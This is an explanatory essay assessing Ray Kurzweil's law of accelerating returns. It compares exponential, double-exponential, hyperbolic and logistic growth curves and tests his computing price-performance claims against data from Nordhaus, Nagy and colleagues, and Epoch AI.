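# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its claim of double-exponential growth

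## What Kurzweil claims, and the growth curves involved

The law of accelerating returns is a claim by the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that evolutionary processes speed up because they build each new stage with the tools of the one before. He counts technology among these processes. He uses the law to forecast that, around 2045, technical change will become so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. He calls that period the singularity. He also makes the stronger claim that computing power per dollar has grown "double-exponentially", meaning that its percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially.

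Much of the dispute over the law depends on which growth curve people have in mind. Kurzweil switches between exponential and double-exponential growth, sometimes within a sentence. Some readers think he also claims a third kind, growth that reaches infinity on a definite date, but he has denied this since 2001. Assessing the evidence therefore requires first distinguishing these curves.

### From an inventor's problem to a law

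Kurzweil was the principal developer of the first optical character recognition system that could read any typeface, and he later worked on speech recognition and music synthesisers. He is now a principal researcher at Google. He started forecasting because an invention takes years to finish, and by then the components, prices and markets around it have changed. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, and seldom because the laboratory cannot get them to work. He therefore modelled how processors, memory and communications improved, so that he could design a product for the world in which it would go on sale. During the 1990s he collected data on information technologies and turned the models into a general theory.

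Kurzweil named the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). An online index of book passages titled *Law of Accelerating Returns* reproduces his definition, which is odd by later standards: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". He explains that the interval between important events grows shorter. He presents the law as a sub-law of a broader "Law of Time and Chaos" and chose its name to distinguish it from the law of diminishing returns. In this version he doesn't specify what to measure, so anyone who wants to test the law must first decide which events count.

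Two years later, Kurzweil (2001) published the version that most people discuss, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which sets out the theory as a list of propositions, with equations and computing data. He put the essay on his website on 7 March 2001, and a volume on Alan Turing reprinted it in 2004 with an abstract that describes "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". Also in 2004, the website Edge asked scientists and writers to name a law after themselves, and Kurzweil (2004) responded with a longer list of similar propositions in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*.

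Kurzweil has since stated the claim with varying strength. In 2001 he wrote that "we find" double-exponential growth across technologies. His 2005 book repeats the sentence almost unchanged, except that "we find" becomes "we often find". *How to Create a Mind* (2012) describes the growth of computing per dollar as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential over 110 years. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates the law in one modest sentence: information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Its graph shows computing power per dollar as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which indicates ordinary exponential growth, since a double exponential would curve upwards.

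### The argument of the 2001 essay

Kurzweil's argument starts with feedback, in which the more capable methods produced by one stage of an evolutionary process help to create the next. His biological example is DNA, which provided a record of evolution's experiments and so made later ones faster. His technical example is computer design. In a talk for Edge, he said that the first designers worked with pencil and paper and assembled their machines with screwdrivers and wire, while their successors set some high-level parameters and used software to work out twelve layers of intermediate design. If the speed of progress is proportional to the capability already accumulated, growth is exponential, but this step alone does not make it double-exponential.

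Kurzweil says that "order" increases in such a process, by which he means how well information fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for living things and profit for a program that trades shares. In 2004 he distinguished order from complexity, since a theory that unifies two others can be simpler than either and fit its purpose better. This distinction makes the idea more sensible but harder to measure, because nobody has a common unit for the fitness of a cell, a printing press and a microchip.

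Kurzweil then turns from order to "returns", meaning the speed, cost-effectiveness or general power of the process, which he says also grow exponentially. Returns, unlike order, can be measured, at least for particular technologies, by counting the calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys, for example, or the bases of DNA that a laboratory reads in a day.

Kurzweil attributes the double exponential to rising investment. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which speeds it up further. He calls the result "a second level of exponential growth". In the 2004 version he adds that each chip gets more powerful for its price while the number of chips that manufacturers produce also grows exponentially. This premise is separate from the first feedback loop and easier to doubt. Someone could accept that tools help to make better tools without believing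 that spending on them will grow exponentially for another half-century. Without the rising spending, his equations produce a simple exponential, which he calls a "regular Moore's Law" after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

He then applies the scheme to biology and to technology, which he treats as a continuation of biological evolution. In his account, cells took billions of years to emerge, the major body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a fundamental change of technique took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years.

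The last step addresses the objection that every exponential trend runs into a limit. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of a trend within a single technical method, which he calls a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Before it levels off, though, another method takes over, and the long-run exponential is a cascade of these S-curves. According to the 2004 text, research money flows to possible successors as a method nears its limit, and one of them usually has a foothold already. Around 1960, for example, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum inside them, transistors were already well established in portable radios.

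That reasonably explains why firms look for a successor, but not why there should always be one to find. For that, Kurzweil relies mostly on the historical record, since by his count computing has changed paradigm at least four times. He also writes in 2001 that matter and energy can hold only so much intelligence, and that this will limit growth within a couple of centuries, though not in the twenty-first. So he too expects the overall curve to flatten eventually, and he disagrees with people who believe in S-curves about how high the ceiling is and when technology will reach it.

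### Three claims that go by one name

Writers on the law, Kurzweil included, tend to run together three assertions that could be true or false independently.

One claim is that the overall rate of technological progress, which Kurzweil also calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles about every ten years. A fixed doubling time means simple exponential growth. In 2001 he adds in a parenthesis that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially, which would make the growth double exponential, but he leaves this out when he calculates figures from the claim.

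Another claim concerns price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. Here Kurzweil does assert a double exponential, with doubling times that shrank from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. This claim has the most data behind it. The decade-doubling claim could still be true if this one is false, and would not be proved if this one is true, since computers might improve rapidly while medicine, transport and building do not.

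The singularity is a separate claim about how the growth will feel. In 2001, Kurzweil described it as a "nearly vertical" phase in which technology would seem to people of today to be growing at infinite speed. He added that mathematically there is no discontinuity and growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", a point he repeated in 2005. In 2024, he explained that he borrows the word from mathematics and physics as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such radical change, and that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

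Kurzweil's illustrations are consistent with his denial that growth becomes infinite. In 2001 he suggested that scientists who think a million times faster than we do would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so a very large but finite speed-up accounts for all of that progress.

This is easy to miss because, in the same essay, Kurzweil writes that growth will "appear to explode into infinity" and mentions the limited perspective of contemporary humans only at the end of the sentence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the name "singularity" as the point where a mathematical function, in this case the rate of progress, breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. The next sentence attributes an "exponential trend" to Kurzweil, but an exponential function remains finite at every finite time.

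In 2005 Kurzweil wrote of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but a simple exponential has no knee. Growth at 7% a year looks the same over any century once the vertical axis is rescaled, flat at the left and steep at the right, so where the steep part seems to begin depends on the scale of the graph. Dating the singularity therefore requires a standard outside the growth curve, such as the speed at which unaided people can follow events. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he says that the rupture exists from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity".

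### Four growth curves

The relevant curves differ in whether and how the percentage growth rate changes over time or as the quantity grows. Here *x* is the quantity, *x′* is its increase per year, and *r* is the growth rate at the start.

In exponential growth, *x′ = r·x*, so the growth rate is a fixed share of the current size and the doubling time is constant. The absolute increase still gets larger each year. With *r* = 0.07 per year, a quantity that starts at 1 grows by 0.07 a year at first and by about 77 a year after a century. Kurzweil's statement that the rate of change is itself accelerating is therefore true even of simple exponential growth.

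In double-exponential growth the equation has the same form, but the growth rate *r* itself rises by a fixed percentage each year: *x′ = r(t)·x*, with *r′ = g·r*. Each doubling of *x* therefore takes less time than the last, but *x* is still finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, *x′ = r·x²*. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity's size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A quantity that starts at 1 becomes infinite after 1/*r* years. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, but Kurzweil says he does not mean the word in that sense.

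In logistic growth, *x′ = r·x·(1 − x/K)*, where *K* is the ceiling. While *x* is small compared with *K*, the term in parentheses is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when *x* is half of *K* and slows toward zero as *x* approaches *K*.

All four curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow by 7% a year, which is close to Kurzweil's doubling per decade. The double exponential's growth rate rises by 1.2% a year, roughly as in the formula he fitted to twentieth-century computing. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

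| Curve | After 14 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.7 | 33 | 1,100 |
| Double-exponential | 2.9 | 121 | 750,000 |
| Hyperbolic | 50 | past infinity | past infinity |
| Logistic | 2.6 | 25 | 92 |

After fourteen years the hyperbolic curve is easy to tell apart from the others, and it reaches infinity about three months later. The other three are still within roughly a tenth of one another. Any plausible error in measuring "progress" would hide that gap, as would most errors in measuring computer performance. After a century, one of the three is levelling off just under 100 and another has reached three-quarters of a million.

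Early data therefore cannot distinguish exponential, double-exponential and logistic growth. A decade or two of steep growth does not rule out a ceiling, and fitting an S-curve to the same points is not evidence of one. Even after fifty years, the logistic curve in the table is at 25, compared with 33 for the exponential, and its fastest growth is still sixteen years away. Telling the curves apart requires a long series or an independent reason to expect a limit at a particular height. The hyperbolic curve stands out so soon only because it starts as fast as the others. With a slower start, it too can look exponential for decades.

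Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth are closer than the table suggests. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows this with two equations. In the first, *x′ = (1 + log x)·x*, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *x*, and the solution is a double exponential, which is finite at all times. The second equation squares the logarithm, and its solution becomes infinite after about 1.6 units of time.

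Sandberg also identifies a weakness in Kurzweil's model. The second exponential comes from resources for computing, which the equations simply assume grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg says it is unclear why these resources should not depend on knowledge, for instance because a more knowledgeable economy is richer. With such positive feedback, the model would essentially become hyperbolic, though his logarithmic example suggests that very weak feedback could avoid this. The objection has some force, since Kurzweil's own verbal account says that resources flow in because the process has become more effective. Taken literally, that account is closer to hyperbolic growth than his equations are.

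Kurzweil has answered the general worry in an exchange with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term singularity, and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had explored models in which computers speed up the growth of knowledge so much that it becomes infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil replied, in the passage Sandberg quotes, that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value for *n* users is then proportional to *n* log *n*, which points to a double exponential. By Sandberg's account, Kurzweil thought the data might justify that much, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. His model therefore only partly explains why he excludes infinity. He also used a judgement about what is physically credible to choose among models. Of the nine meanings of "technological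 singularity" that Sandberg lists, infinite progress in finite time is the one that few if any authors find plausible.

### The 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress "at today's rate". This is his best-known number, and it is a good test of which curve he is using. He repeated it in 2004 and 2005, and an essay containing it appears again in an anniversary collection, Kurzweil (2020), *celebrating*.

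The arithmetic assumes only that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, it is 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020, and 1,024 by 2100. If each decade is credited with the rate at its end, the first decade yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years of progress.

Counting each decade at its closing rate overstates progress, since the rate is lower during the decade than at its end. If progress accumulates continuously, the century yields about 14,800 years of progress. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230. The phrase "on the order of" covers all three totals, and the choice among them doesn't change the shape of the curve.

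Kurzweil's other figures show that he counted each decade's progress at the rate reached by the end of that decade. He says a century's worth of progress will take only 25 calendar years. His method gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and the remaining 40 in five years at eight times the initial rate. A continuous count gives about thirty calendar years instead. *Escape velocity*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of change in 90 years and 20,000 in 100. Counting at end-of-decade rates gives 10,220 and 20,460, with half of the century's progress in its last decade.

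The twentieth century amounts to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000 if the same doublings are run backwards and each decade is counted at the rate reached at its end. Kurzweil gives this figure in 2004 and 2005, but in 2001 he gave 25. The twenty-first century then has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, which is his "about a thousand times". This ratio is the same under every method of counting because the two centuries are ten doublings apart.

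Kurzweil writes in the 2005 book that another twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years, and the same again only seven. He is talking about equal amounts of progress, and a rate that doubles each decade produces these two intervals: on a continuous count, about 24 years' worth in the first fourteen years and another 24 in the next seven. The third, fourth and fifth equal amounts then take 4.7, 3.5 and 2.8 years. The intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. The historian Michael Bess reads a steeper curve into the passage. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his own book, he takes it to mean that the process doubles in fourteen years, doubles again in seven, "and so on", and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If the intervals did keep halving, growth would be hyperbolic, because they would add up to 28 years and progress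 would become infinite in 2028.

This arithmetic assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade and provides no evidence that it does. It turns that assumption into a memorable number, but the unit, a year of progress at the rate of 2000, can't be measured with any existing instrument. The arithmetic does show that Kurzweil's figure of twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century assumes a constant doubling time, not double-exponential growth. If the rate of progress started by doubling each decade and its growth rate then rose by 1.2% a year, as in the double-exponential row of the table, the century would bring about three million years of progress.

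## Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's claim that computing power per dollar grows double-exponentially is the easiest part of his law to check. Nobody can measure a year of progress, but price-performance can be calculated from a machine's price and specifications. He offers a graph of 49 machines, equations that would explain its shape, and a formula he fitted to the points. The graph could be right even if the equations are wrong, and a formula that describes the twentieth century well could still fail in the twenty-first.

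### The 49 machines

In 2001 Kurzweil plotted the instructions per second delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year in 2001.

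Kurzweil sorts computing machines into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar was already growing before integrated circuits, and Moore's law describes only this fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected transistors to reach their minimum size by 2019, with features only a few atoms wide, and named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm.

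Kurzweil prefers speed per dollar to a count of transistors because it also captures design improvements, such as starting one instruction before the last has finished. The Yale economist Nordhaus supports him in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which estimates that computing power grew 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law alone would imply.

The weak point of the graph is the sample. Some machines are famous because they were good value, others because they were first, helped win a war or predicted an election result. If the early machines in the list were expensive firsts and the late ones were ordinary machines chosen for their value, the line would steepen without any change in the pace of invention. The source notes to the version in the 2005 book, under the heading *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*,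 list online timelines of computer history, a magazine article and an army history of its own computers. These are reasonable sources, but they don't provide a rule for choosing which machines to include.

Still, Kurzweil was not alone in noticing that growth was speeding up. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, describes a hundred years of doublings and says that "progress seems to be accelerating". It also gives a doubling time of five years for the field's scientific literature, far longer than for its hardware.

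### The equations

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. *V* is computing power per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, *V = C₁·W*, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so that *dW/dt = C₂·V*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W*.

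This is simple exponential growth at the rate *C₁·C₂*.

To get the bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, *N*, and assumes that it grows exponentially at some rate *b*. New knowledge now depends on all the computing that the world buys, *N·V*, and the equation becomes

*dW/dt = a·e^(bt)·W*,

where *a* combines the constants with the initial level of spending. Dividing both sides by *W* shows that the growth rate of knowledge is *a·e^(bt)*, which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

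*ln W = ln W₀ + (a/b)·(e^(bt) − 1)*.

The logarithm of *W* contains an exponential, so *W* is a true double exponential, and so is *V*. Kurzweil's conclusion follows from his assumptions.

The formula Kurzweil gives as the solution to his differential equation, *V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)*, is an exponential of *t* squared, not the double exponential he calls it. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals *Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²)*. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the differential equation requires it to rise by the same percentage.

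The slip is easy to overlook because both curves bend upwards on a logarithmic axis and diverge slowly. If each rises by 14.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the twentieth century, as in Kurzweil's fitted formula, then the printed solution, starting from 1900, adds 43 in the twenty-first century and 72 in the twenty-second. A double exponential with the fitted formula's constants adds 49 and then 166. Kurzweil didn't use the printed solution for his forecasts.

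### The fitted formula

The forecasts come from a separate formula, which he says matches the data for the twentieth century:

*log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11*.

Here time appears in the exponent of a term that is itself an exponent, so this formula is a true double exponential. In 1900 the right-hand side is −5, so $1,000 bought a machine that could do one calculation in about 28 hours.

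| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |

The formula agrees fairly well with the doubling times Kurzweil states in words. It gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950, 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, and about 1.5 years from 1966 to 2000, so his "every year" applies at most to the end of that last period.

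The second exponential is much slower than the first. The growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year and takes 57 years to double. Over 25 years, the doubling time of computing power per dollar shrinks by only about a quarter, for example from 1.6 years in 1975 to 1.2 in 2000. Testing for the acceleration therefore requires either many decades of data or a forecast old enough for any error to show.

### How much the model depends on its assumptions

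The formula can also be used to check the model's equations. In the model, spending on computing grows at a rate *b*, and the growth rate of computing power rises at the same rate. The fitted value of *b* is 1.2% a year. If the model and the formula were both correct, spending would have grown at that rate over the twentieth century.

Annual spending on computing grew far faster than 1.2% a year. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. He also reports that computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the total capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, so they grew nearly 6% a year faster than capital in general. Capital isn't the same as annual spending, but no plausible conversion would bring 6% down to 1.2%. If *b* had been 6%, a doubling time of 2.2 years in 1950 would have shrunk to less than seven weeks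 by 2000.

So the equations make computing respond too strongly to money, to knowledge or to both. The assumption about knowledge is the more delicate one. Kurzweil takes the pace of discovery to be exactly proportional to what people already know, and it is worth seeing what happens when the proportion is slightly off. Replacing *W* with *W^φ* gives

*dW/dt = a·e^(bt)·W^φ*.

The exponent *φ* measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of new knowledge. When *φ* equals 1, doubling knowledge doubles the pace at the same level of spending, and the result is Kurzweil's double exponential. When *φ* is below 1, doubling knowledge less than doubles the pace, and growth settles into a simple exponential at the rate *b/(1 − φ)*, even though spending is still growing exponentially. When *φ* is above 1, *W* becomes infinite at a finite date.

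Small departures of *φ* from 1 change the outcome within a lifetime or two. If the model starts in 1900 with the formula's initial growth rate, and spending grows at 1.2% a year, computing power becomes infinite in 1944 with a *φ* of 1.1 and in 2072 with a *φ* of 1.01. With a *φ* of 0.9, price-performance improves by about six orders of magnitude during the twentieth century instead of more than fourteen. Double-exponential growth lies between these two kinds of growth, and the model produces it only because Kurzweil chose an exponent of exactly 1.

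Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. He argues that power should rise faster than that, because improvements such as better circuit wiring and better instruction scheduling multiply each other's effects. This is a fair point about engineering, but it pushes the model towards infinite computing power at a finite date, which he rejects. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) note in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that some of the equations in the appendix to his 2005 book can also reach infinity at a finite date, and that he sets those solutions aside in favour of the double exponential.

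There is some evidence that *φ* is below 1. Under Wright's law, which engineers have long used, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) points out that Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. Exponentially growing production then yields simple exponential improvement, as in the model with *φ* below 1. The real growth of spending also fits such a model better. If spending grew at 6% a year and *φ* were 0.9, price-performance would eventually double every 1.2 years, the pace that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. This example is not an estimate of *φ*, but it shows that Kurzweil could have observed the pace of 2000 without double-exponential growth.

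### Nordhaus's longer series

Nordhaus's study covers 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He measures how many times a second a machine can perform a standard set of tasks, with the speed of a person using pencil and paper set to one. Since no single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he links several measures, from the time needed for an addition to suites of programs that include chess and weather models. The cost includes the machine's purchase price, spread over its life, and its estimated running costs.

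Errors could accumulate over a chain of this length, so Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index. The difference is trivial compared with a total improvement in the trillions.

The table sets his estimates beside Kurzweil's formula. The annual rates are continuously compounded.

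| Period | Annual fall in cost (Nordhaus) | Time for cost to halve | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula, mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | 3.0 years (for 1925) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
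| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two series show similar computing power per dollar at the end of the century but different paths to it. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing changed little until about 1945, when it began to fall at a rate that no other product has matched. The fall then slowed for three decades and sped up again around 1985. Only the changes of 1945 and 1985 are statistically significant, and Nordhaus leaves the cause of the slowdown open.

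Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the period before World War II. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance improving about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945, while Nordhaus finds perhaps a tenfold gain in computing capability from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Nordhaus warns that the early data are poor, with estimates for the same machine differing by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the gap. Part of it probably arises because he includes operating costs, which for a hand-driven calculator include the operator's labor. The bend in Kurzweil's graph depends heavily on its early points, and Nordhaus's careful reconstruction of the same period shows a flat line followed by a jump.

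Nordhaus's figures lend some support to acceleration after the war. He puts the annual fall in cost at 37% between 1945 and 1980 and at 64% after 1980, though the rate rose in a step rather than gradually. His figures also fit poorly with the idea that growth depends on moving from one paradigm to the next. He distinguishes seven stages of computing where Kurzweil has five paradigms, and he emphasises that the enormous gains of the last three decades in his series came from improving one technology, the microprocessor, with a basic computer architecture that dates from 1946.

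### Testing for acceleration

Nagy and colleagues, mostly based at the Santa Fe Institute, tested whether the bend is statistically real and which curve fits it best. They used a database that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006, which tracks six measures of information technology: storage density, bandwidth and calculations per second, and the same three per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The data include only record-setting machines, so Nagy and colleagues had much less freedom to choose examples than Kurzweil had with his famous computers.

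Koh and Magee had drawn straight lines through the data on a logarithmic scale. Nagy and colleagues replaced the straight line with a flexible family of curves,

*y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)*.

When the shape parameter *λ* is zero, the curve is a simple exponential. When it is negative, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a date determined by the other parameters. The fit also accounted for the tendency of machines built close together in time to lie on the same side of the trend. A run of such machines can look like a bend where there is none. In all six series, *λ* was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so doubling times had shrunk.

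This is the best evidence that Kurzweil has for his claim about the twentieth century. It shows that he was right to reject a single straight line and that the acceleration extends to storage and communications, but not that the growth was double-exponential. Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of simple exponentials joined at a breakpoint, and compared all the fits on accuracy, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-piece curve beat the hyperbolic one in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic one in four. The differences were too small to settle the ranking. Nagy and colleagues wrote that the double exponential came third "in a very close race", and they did not rule out that it would predict best.

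The curves nearly coincide within the data but imply very different futures. The hyperbolic fit has to break down, since no computer can be infinitely fast, and the margins of error on the dates when it reaches infinity are too wide to be useful. In the two-piece version, the acceleration is already over, because it happened at a single unexplained break and the doubling time is constant on each side. Nagy and colleagues don't much like this version, because a model that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to expect that there won't be another. But it is close to what Nordhaus found, and a long run of simple exponential growth since the Second World War would be enough to produce the two-piece pattern.

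Other researchers still use a simple exponential for long-run forecasts. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* assigns each technology a single constant rate of improvement and treats S-curves in shorter stretches of data as temporary. It also interprets the evidence as suggesting that, over the long term, Moore's law does not depend on measures of effort such as the total number of patents. If that is right, rising resources would not produce the second exponential that Kurzweil attributes to them.

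### Computer chips since 2000

Data since 2001 are a better test of Kurzweil's formula because he could not have fitted it to them. Under the formula, the doubling time for computing power per dollar falls from 1.2 years in 2000 to about 0.9 in 2025.

The doubling time for computing power per dollar seems to have lengthened rather than shortened. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, account for cloud computing and new types of chip and find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly from the mid-2010s on. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.5 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and 2.1 years for the GPUs that researchers use for machine learning. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives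 nearly the same figures.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and AI, has since estimated price-performance from sales of 24 AI chips between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, weighting each chip by what buyers spent on it. Performance per 2025 dollar grew by 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). This does not necessarily mean that growth is accelerating again, because the interval includes the older estimate for machine-learning chips and the method is different. The data also cover only three years, and price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

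The result is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, after inflation, which is again a doubling about every 1.7 years. Under Kurzweil's formula, price-performance would have risen about 770-fold over those nine years.

Comparing levels takes more care, because the meaning of "a calculation" has changed. AI chips gain much of their speed by working with shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Epoch multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers used. The table divides three of Epoch's figures by eight to express them as 8-bit calculations, a low precision that favours the chips. The third column assumes that Kurzweil's constant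 dollars are year-2000 dollars. American consumer prices have risen by nearly 90% since then.

| Chip, at its 2025 price | 8-bit calculations per second per $1,000 of 2025 | Per $1,000 of 2000 | Formula for 2025 is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 ($26,000) | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 350 times |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 150 times |
| Google TPU v6e | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 60 times |

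The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* gives the H100 1.3 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second per $1,000. That is 1.7 times the figure in the second column, even though the post assumes a price of about $30,600. The two must be using different ratings of the chip's peak speed. This difference is small compared with a shortfall by a factor of several hundred.

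Most of the remaining choices in the comparison favour Kurzweil. The speeds are theoretical maximums. The price of the Google chip is roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably pay more. The prices cover only the chip or its module, while Kurzweil's series consisted of whole machines. In 2005, according to Nordhaus, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor. Even if every operation on a single bit counted as a calculation, which nobody would accept for the machines of 1950, the GB300 would fall short of the formula by a factor of about 19.

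Kurzweil's figures for 2000 and later assume neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones, particularly on partly analog hardware. The chips in the table are also neural-network hardware, and they are so cheap mainly because they use low-precision arithmetic, so the right comparison is with the formula's full 2025 value of 5 × 10¹⁶. Dividing that by a hundred for conventional calculations would give 5 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the chips' figures. It isn't clear that the formula includes the hundredfold difference, since its curve runs through 2000 without a jump. If it doesn't, his forecast for neural-network calculations was a hundred times higher still.

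The second exponential alone does not explain the shortfall. Even if price-performance had followed a simple exponential, doubling every 1.2 years from the formula's level in 2000, $1,000 would have bought about 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2025, over ten times what the GB300 provides. Still, growth has not come close to stopping. Kurzweil (2006) said in a talk that price-performance had doubled 24 times since he arrived at MIT, which was in the mid-1960s. That is about 1.7 years per doubling, so AI chips are now improving at roughly the average pace of those four decades.

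Kurzweil lowered his forecasts before he changed his description of the curve. In his 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*. The 2001 formula reaches that level by 2026. In his 2006 talk, he still called the growth "actually double exponential". The essay he reissued in 2020 still described price-performance as "now doubling about once a year", which is faster than any of Epoch's estimates.

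The roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale in Kurzweil's 2024 book fits the recent data better than double-exponential growth does. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on his forecasts, notes that the book still focuses on price-performance but makes no quantified predictions. It adds that, by Kurzweil's own data, the machines of 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ operations per second per $1,000 that he had expected. They therefore reached about 10¹⁴, up from the 2.5 billion given by his formula for 2000, which is about fifteen doublings in 23 years. This implies an average doubling time of about a year and a half, half a year longer than the one he reported in 2001.

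## Historical milestones and the appearance of acceleration

Kurzweil's computing data cover little more than a century, but he means his law to apply to every evolutionary process since life began. For the longer period he relies on the "Countdown to Singularity" charts in his 2005 book, which plot turning points in biology and human history. The events crowd together towards the present, but they follow a hyperbolic curve, and Kurzweil says he does not claim hyperbolic growth.

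### What the countdown charts plot

Each point on a countdown chart represents an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. In the main versions, both scales are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of a billion years or more in the distant past to gaps of decades in the twentieth century.

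Kurzweil reads the line as "continual acceleration", with biological evolution leading directly into technology. The shrinking gaps do mean that events come faster, but a slope of about 1 also means that the gap after each event is a fixed share, here roughly half, of the time between that event and the present. After an event a billion years ago, the next came about 500 million years later, and after an event a thousand years ago, the next came about 500 years later.

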